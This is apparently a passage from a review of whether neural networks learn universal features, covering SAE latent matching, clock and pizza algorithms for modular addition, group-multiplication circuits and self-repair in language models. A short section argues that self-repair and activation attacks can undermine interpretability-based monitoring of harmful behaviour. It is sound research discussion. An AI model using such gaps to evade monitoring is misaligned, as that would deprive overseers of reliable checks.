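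Other critics question whether the evidence supports the Platonic claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity rises with performance only by the nearest-neighbour measure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange criteria for agreement in a lattice. The Platonic claim is agreement at the top, but neighbour overlap is near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It raises the disjunction problem of explaining why a state represents one property and not a disjunction of everything that activates it. Even if two networks had perfect neighbour overlap, that would not settle whether they represent French or parliamentary language.

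### Translating embeddings without paired texts

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) provides stronger evidence of shared structure, though only for text. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one embedding model's vectors for whole texts into another's. The training data includes no text embedded by both models, so the method has to match the two sets of vectors by their shape alone.

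When vec2vec translated vectors from the Granite model into the space of another model, GTR, the correct vector was the closest to the translation 99% of the time, and 95% of the time for a third model, GTE. Optimal transport, a standard method for aligning two clouds of points, almost never placed the translation closest to the correct vector. Yet its translations into GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the correct vectors, compared with 0.87 for vec2vec. High cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence of a match here, perhaps because most vectors in a space point in broadly similar directions.

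A map with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of pairs, so flexible translations often make networks look more alike than they are. This can't explain vec2vec's success, because it had no pairs to fit. If the two clouds had unrelated shapes, it could not have matched vectors to texts. But it may have relied on broad patterns in the subject matter of texts, so its success doesn't show that the models share any particular feature, such as one for French.

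### Simple and frequent features

Wang and colleagues found the best matches between Pythia and Mamba among simple latents, such as those for a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Latents that GPT-4o rated as more complex had lower correlations, and latents whose best correlation was below about 0.2 usually had no clear interpretation.

The measure itself may explain part of this pattern. Suppose two latents are active on exactly the same rare tokens, but their strengths on those tokens are unrelated. If each latent's strength when active has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the correlation between them is about

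$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}$$

A latent for one punctuation mark may respond with nearly the same strength every time. If $s$ is a fifth of $\mu$, the correlation is 0.96. For a latent that responds to a broad theme, $s$ may be as large as $\mu$, and the correlation is then only 0.5, even though the matching latents in the two networks are active at exactly the same times. Wang and colleagues noticed such cases among their complex latents, which often matched in theme but differed in strength.

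Matches between simple features are also the weakest evidence that training led two networks to the same features. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights mostly learn latents for single tokens. Two untrained networks with the same tokenizer might therefore have many matching latents of this kind.

The retraining results for GPT-2 show the opposite pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents for phrases, grammar and meanings were the most likely to reappear, while those for word fragments and punctuation were the least reliable. They compared directions instead of activations, and only within one network. Whether simple features recur most may therefore depend on what researchers compare.

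The advantage of frequent features is easier to explain. A feature present on one token in 10,000 would occur about twice in the 22,500 tokens that Lan and colleagues used for the Gemma models, which is too few to match it reliably with a feature in another model. Representing such a rare feature also does little to reduce an SAE's training loss, so the SAE may not learn a latent for it. Wang and colleagues warn that the features their SAEs missed may differ more between models than the features the SAEs found.

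Ognev and colleagues looked for less obvious features. They took 13 families of concepts from earlier research and searched for latents that responded to each concept in all four models. Most candidates failed, often because they tracked a related topic rather than the concept itself. They report six, including one for positive or negative evaluation that works in two languages. Abstract features can therefore recur across models, but this search doesn't show that they usually do.

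### Seeds, sizes, architectures and data

The studies support generalisations of different strength depending on what changes between networks.

| What changes | Main evidence | What we can expect in another network |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Gurnee and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | counterparts for most common latents, almost as good as a second SAE on the same network would give; very few matching units |
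| Size | Lan and colleagues | a related arrangement of the latents that can be paired, mostly in middle layers and within a family of models |
| Architecture | Wang and colleagues; Ognev and colleagues | many latents active on the same text, if the networks are small language models trained on similar text |
| Training data | Koepke and colleagues | shared broad categories, even between images and text; little agreement on details |

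The evidence is weakest for training data, because none of these studies changed only the data. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same dataset. The four models in *SharedSAE* come from different developers, but all were trained on large amounts of web text. Vision and language models learn from very different data, but they also differ in design, objective and type of input, so we can't tell which of these differences causes the mismatch in details.

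Shared data could produce shared features in two ways. Different texts might have the same underlying structure, in which case we should expect the same features in networks trained on any similar text. Or the networks might have learned the peculiarities of the same documents. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train two networks of the same design on collections with no documents in common, then two more on the same collection, and compare how many latents recur in each pair. For French, they could give one network only novels and the other only legal texts. A latent that was active on French recipes in both networks would be hard to explain by shared documents.

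## Do networks that share a feature use it in the same way?

The French law is about what a feature does, so finding that many networks represent French is not enough to support it. Later layers could use the same representation differently in each network. This is hard to check for French, because nobody knows the full algorithm a language model uses to continue a text. Small networks that learn a single arithmetic task are easier to study, because researchers can try to work out and compare their whole algorithms.

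### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do. On a clock with 12 hours, 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 positions instead of 12, and many of them learned to arrange the numbers in circles. On such a circle, the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p$$

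where $p$ is the number of positions and $k$ is how many positions apart consecutive numbers lie. A network usually has several circles with different values of $k$. A number's place on one of these circles is a periodic feature, and two algorithms can make use of it.

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and others had described earlier, adds the angles of the two inputs. To do this, the network has to multiply their coordinates, because $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. Each possible answer $c$ then gets a logit, which is its score before the network turns scores into probabilities:

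$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The pizza algorithm averages the two inputs instead, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, but some lie on opposite sides of the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 10 + 10 both make 8, and their midpoints are at 4 and 10. The network therefore has to treat opposite points alike, which it can do with absolute values. Two ReLU units are enough to compute one, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The logits are then approximately

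$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows its effect on a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, for four sums whose answer is 8.

| Sum | Clock: logit of 8 | Clock: lead over 7 and 9 | Pizza: logit of 8 | Pizza: lead over 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
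| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. These pairs have different sums, but the pizza algorithm gives every possible answer a logit of zero for all of them. The generalisation "if a network represents both numbers on the circle, the right answer gets the highest logit" therefore has no exceptions for clocks, but fails for pizzas when the inputs are opposite each other. This is the sort of exception Fodor described, because it is specific to one realiser. We can predict which inputs will cause it, but someone who had studied only clocks would have no reason to expect it.

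With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for pairs of inputs that differed by certain amounts. When they did the same to a clock network, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs.

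An intact pizza network gets every sum right because its circles are weak on different inputs. The three main circles in one network had $k$ equal to 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 26, their factors are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34. If the circles have equal weight, the right answer gets a total logit of 0.90, compared with 3 for a clock with the same circles. The right answer still has the highest logit, but by a smaller margin than in the clock. A researcher who looked only at the answers of intact networks could not tell the two algorithms apart.

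The algorithm a network learns depends partly on its design. Attention lets a network multiply, so Zhong and colleagues varied the attention available, from uniform attention that ignores the input to ordinary learned attention. Networks with circles mostly learned the pizza algorithm when they had little learned attention and the clock algorithm when they had more. Wider networks needed more learned attention to learn the clock algorithm. A generalisation about how networks use the circles could therefore include a condition about design. The circles are not universal either, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

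### A dispute about the clocks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that these networks learn two algorithms. They describe the input to each unit in the first hidden layer as the sum of two waves, one for each number. If both waves have the same shift $\varphi$, then

$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi) = 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\big)$$

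so the pizza's factor is already present. Together, the units for one circle then receive the disc of midpoints. If the two shifts are independent, the units receive a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps both numbers separate.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in these inputs, as we would expect of a disc. The units in the clock network were also most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They did find tori, but in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

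These findings concern what enters the hidden layer, whereas the clock and pizza formulas describe what comes out of the network. Zhong and colleagues scored networks from 0 to 1 on how the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs, with higher scores meaning less dependence. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Two networks could both start from the disc and process it differently afterwards. In that case, a generalisation about the disc would cover both networks, but one about weak spots in the output would cover only the pizza network.

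### Weak and strong universality

Addition on a clock is an example of a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. The ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, with 120 members. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to take two members of a group, $a$ and $b$, and output the member $ab$ that has the same effect as applying both.

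Their proposed algorithm uses a mathematical tool called a representation, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each member $a$ so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ a logit equal to the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is highest when $c = ab$.

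For addition on a clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The clock algorithm is therefore a special case.

A group has a limited set of basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups with two architectures and four seeds for each, and report that every network used a version of their algorithm, but the selection of representations varied from seed to seed. In 50 runs on five-card shuffles, networks most often learned two representations but sometimes more. They usually learned the "sign" representation, which records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". No network learned the six-dimensional one. Networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but the order of the others varied.

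Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong from weak universality, and take their results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Strong universality means that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that the models share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

After 50 runs, we can be fairly confident that the next network will use the sign representation and that its other representations will come from the known list. But we can't predict which of those it will use, and finding a five-dimensional representation in one network gives us little reason to expect it in the next.

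### Two explanations of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different explanation. They argue that the networks sort the shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put card 1 in position 5, and identify the answer by the cosets it belongs to rather than by multiplying matrices.

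The simplest case has two cosets, even shuffles and odd ones. Suppose a unit receives +1 from the first shuffle if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse from the second shuffle. If both shuffles are even or both are odd, the two inputs cancel and the combined shuffle is even. Otherwise the inputs add up to 2 or −2, and the combined shuffle is odd. Other units do the same with more cosets and more values, and a total of zero always means that the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset.

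Stander and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits their account. The logits are one example. In the standard representation, the trace for a possible answer $c$ is one less than the number of positions where $c$ and $ab$ put the same card.

| Possible answer $c$ | Positions that match $ab$ | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| the correct shuffle | 5 | 4 |
| two cards swapped | 3 | 2 |
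| three cards moved around | 2 | 1 |
| every card in the wrong position | 0 | −1 |

A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching positions would rank all possible answers in the same order, so we have to intervene inside the networks to tell them apart.

Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by replacing every ReLU in trained networks with an absolute value. A ReLU turns −2 into 0, so a single unit misses half of the cases in which the combined shuffle is odd, and the network needs another unit to detect them. An absolute value turns −2 into 2, so one unit could detect all the odd cases. If the coset account is right, the replacement should therefore help, even though the networks never trained with absolute values. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict. They also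 found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1. Chughtai and colleagues had reported recovering the larger matrices too, so the two groups disagree about some of the evidence as well as its interpretation.

This disagreement affects how we should count confirming instances. If the evidence from each network fits two explanations equally well, finding the same evidence in 50 networks doesn't favour either of them. A generalisation such as "these networks multiply matrices" could therefore be false of every network even though the evidence from each one fits it.

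### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues try to unify clocks, pizzas and cosets. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which certain remainders together determine a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

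This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use "approximate cosets", which are runs of neighbouring numbers on one of the circles. Each circle narrows the answer to a different run, and the right answer is where the runs overlap. They call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and treat clocks and pizzas as two ways of implementing it.

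An abstract description like this may restore a law that fails at a lower level, or it may be too permissive to rule anything out. One part of the proposal, a theorem about first-layer units, adds little to the assumption behind it. McCracken and colleagues assume that each unit computes a wave, and prove that the units are active only on approximate cosets. But any wave is positive on a run of neighbouring points, and the definition of an approximate coset hardly limits the run's length. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem.

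That assumption could have been false, and so could their prediction about the number of circles. They prove that if a network chooses $m$ circles at random for numbers up to $n$, the right answer's logit will exceed every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own value, with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four circles are enough for $n = 59$, six for $n = 590$ and eight for $n = 5900$. The number of circles in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. In most settings, McCracken and colleagues could replace the first-layer units with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which learned about $n/2$ circles, and the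 researchers don't know why.

The abstract description therefore supports a real generalisation about the number of circles that covers both clocks and pizzas. But it leaves out the factor that distinguishes them, so someone who knew only that a network implements the abstract algorithm couldn't predict that it would fail on nearly opposite inputs with one circle left. By Shapiro's test, clocks and pizzas would still be different realisations, because they add in different ways. Whether to use the abstract description depends on which effect we want to predict.

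### Layers that compensate for one another

Even within a single large language model, the parts that produce an effect can change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They gave it prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured in two ways how important each layer was to the answer.

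The direct effect is what a layer's output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer without passing through other layers. The total effect is how much that logit changes if an experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and lets the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

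When a layer is removed, later layers compensate. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later non-attention layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Compensation typically made up about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training and so encourages backups to form. Later papers on this effect, called self-repair, include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

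Self-repair makes ablation a poor way to show that a network doesn't use a feature. It could also partly explain why silencing a French unit had much less effect in the larger Pythia model than in the small one. A researcher could check this by comparing the unit's direct and total effects in both models. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so we can't assume that single features show the same 70% self-repair.

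The French law could mean either that an active French feature directly raises the logits of French words, or that removing the feature lowers the probability of those words. We should separate these two versions because the first could be true in a network where the second is false or barely true.

### An argument against causal-mechanistic explanation

Some AI safety researchers cite self-repair to argue that causal-mechanistic explanations are of limited use for making AI systems safe. Interpretability usually assumes that we can divide a network into causal parts, find out what each part does, and predict the network's behaviour from them. But if a network can produce the same behaviour through different parts, knowing one set doesn't tell us what will happen when that set is missing. These researchers also cite experiments showing that attackers can change a network's activations while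 preserving its behaviour, and they compare both cases to multiple realisation.

One reply is that stable generalisations may still hold at a higher level. Self-repair, for example, is a measurable regularity, which McGrath and colleagues discovered by intervening on the network's parts. Causal experiments also revealed the pizza algorithm's weak spots. Variety among parts is therefore a problem for explanations that cover only one part, but not for causal explanation in general.

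The reply is more convincing for science than for safety. A generalisation with occasional exceptions can still be a good scientific result, but an attacker can look for the exceptions and exploit them. For the pizza network, we can list in advance the inputs that will cause trouble. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so anyone monitoring one for harmful behaviour can't rely on a higher-level regularity merely existing. They would have to find it and test it against deliberate attempts to break it.

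### The effects of latents

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have consistent effects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose latents that respond to a single word and its variants, because it is clear which logit should fall when they ablate such a latent. They ablated such latents at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, and the word's logit fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers.

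The direction of the effect was therefore fairly general, but its size varied. On average, ablation lowered the logit by 0.52 for latents that respond to numbers and by only 0.06 for those that respond to ordinary nouns. The effect also depended on depth, since removing a latent in an early layer mainly disrupted the layers after it, while removing one in a late layer changed the output directly.

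The effects also depended on who had trained the SAE. Cho and colleagues report that, on the same base model, latents from the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families were hard to replace, while latents from the LlamaScope family were largely redundant. When the researchers ablated a LlamaScope latent, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among possible next words 96 to 98% of the time. They suspect the difference comes from how the developers trained the SAEs, because the choice of activation function did not explain it.

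Since the network is the same, this difference must come from the SAEs. Perhaps one SAE has a latent that contains nearly everything the layer represents about the word, while another SAE divides that information among several latents, so that removing one leaves the rest. A researcher comparing how two networks use French should therefore train both SAEs by the same recipe.

Some generalisations about latents carry over between models better than others. Liu and Deng's ablations had a clear effect in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the latents that promote particular tokens occurred at different depths. In Llama, they were almost absent from the early layers and made up more than half of the latents in the last layer, while in Gemma they were common in early and late layers and rarer in between.

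Liu and Deng attribute this to a difference in design. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into token logits, so a direction that represents an input word also promotes that word as output. Llama uses separate matrices for these two steps. If they are right, an early latent whose writing direction aligns with French words in Gemma might have no counterpart at the same depth in Llama, even if both models represent French there.

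A latent can also affect the output without promoting any particular word. Liu and Deng measured how strongly each latent's writing direction influences the next attention layer, and found that this influence peaked in the middle layers. A French latent in those layers might mainly help the model find relevant earlier words, while one near the output promotes French words directly. Comparing a middle-layer latent in one network with a late-layer latent in another could therefore make the networks seem to use French differently, even if each contains both kinds of latent.
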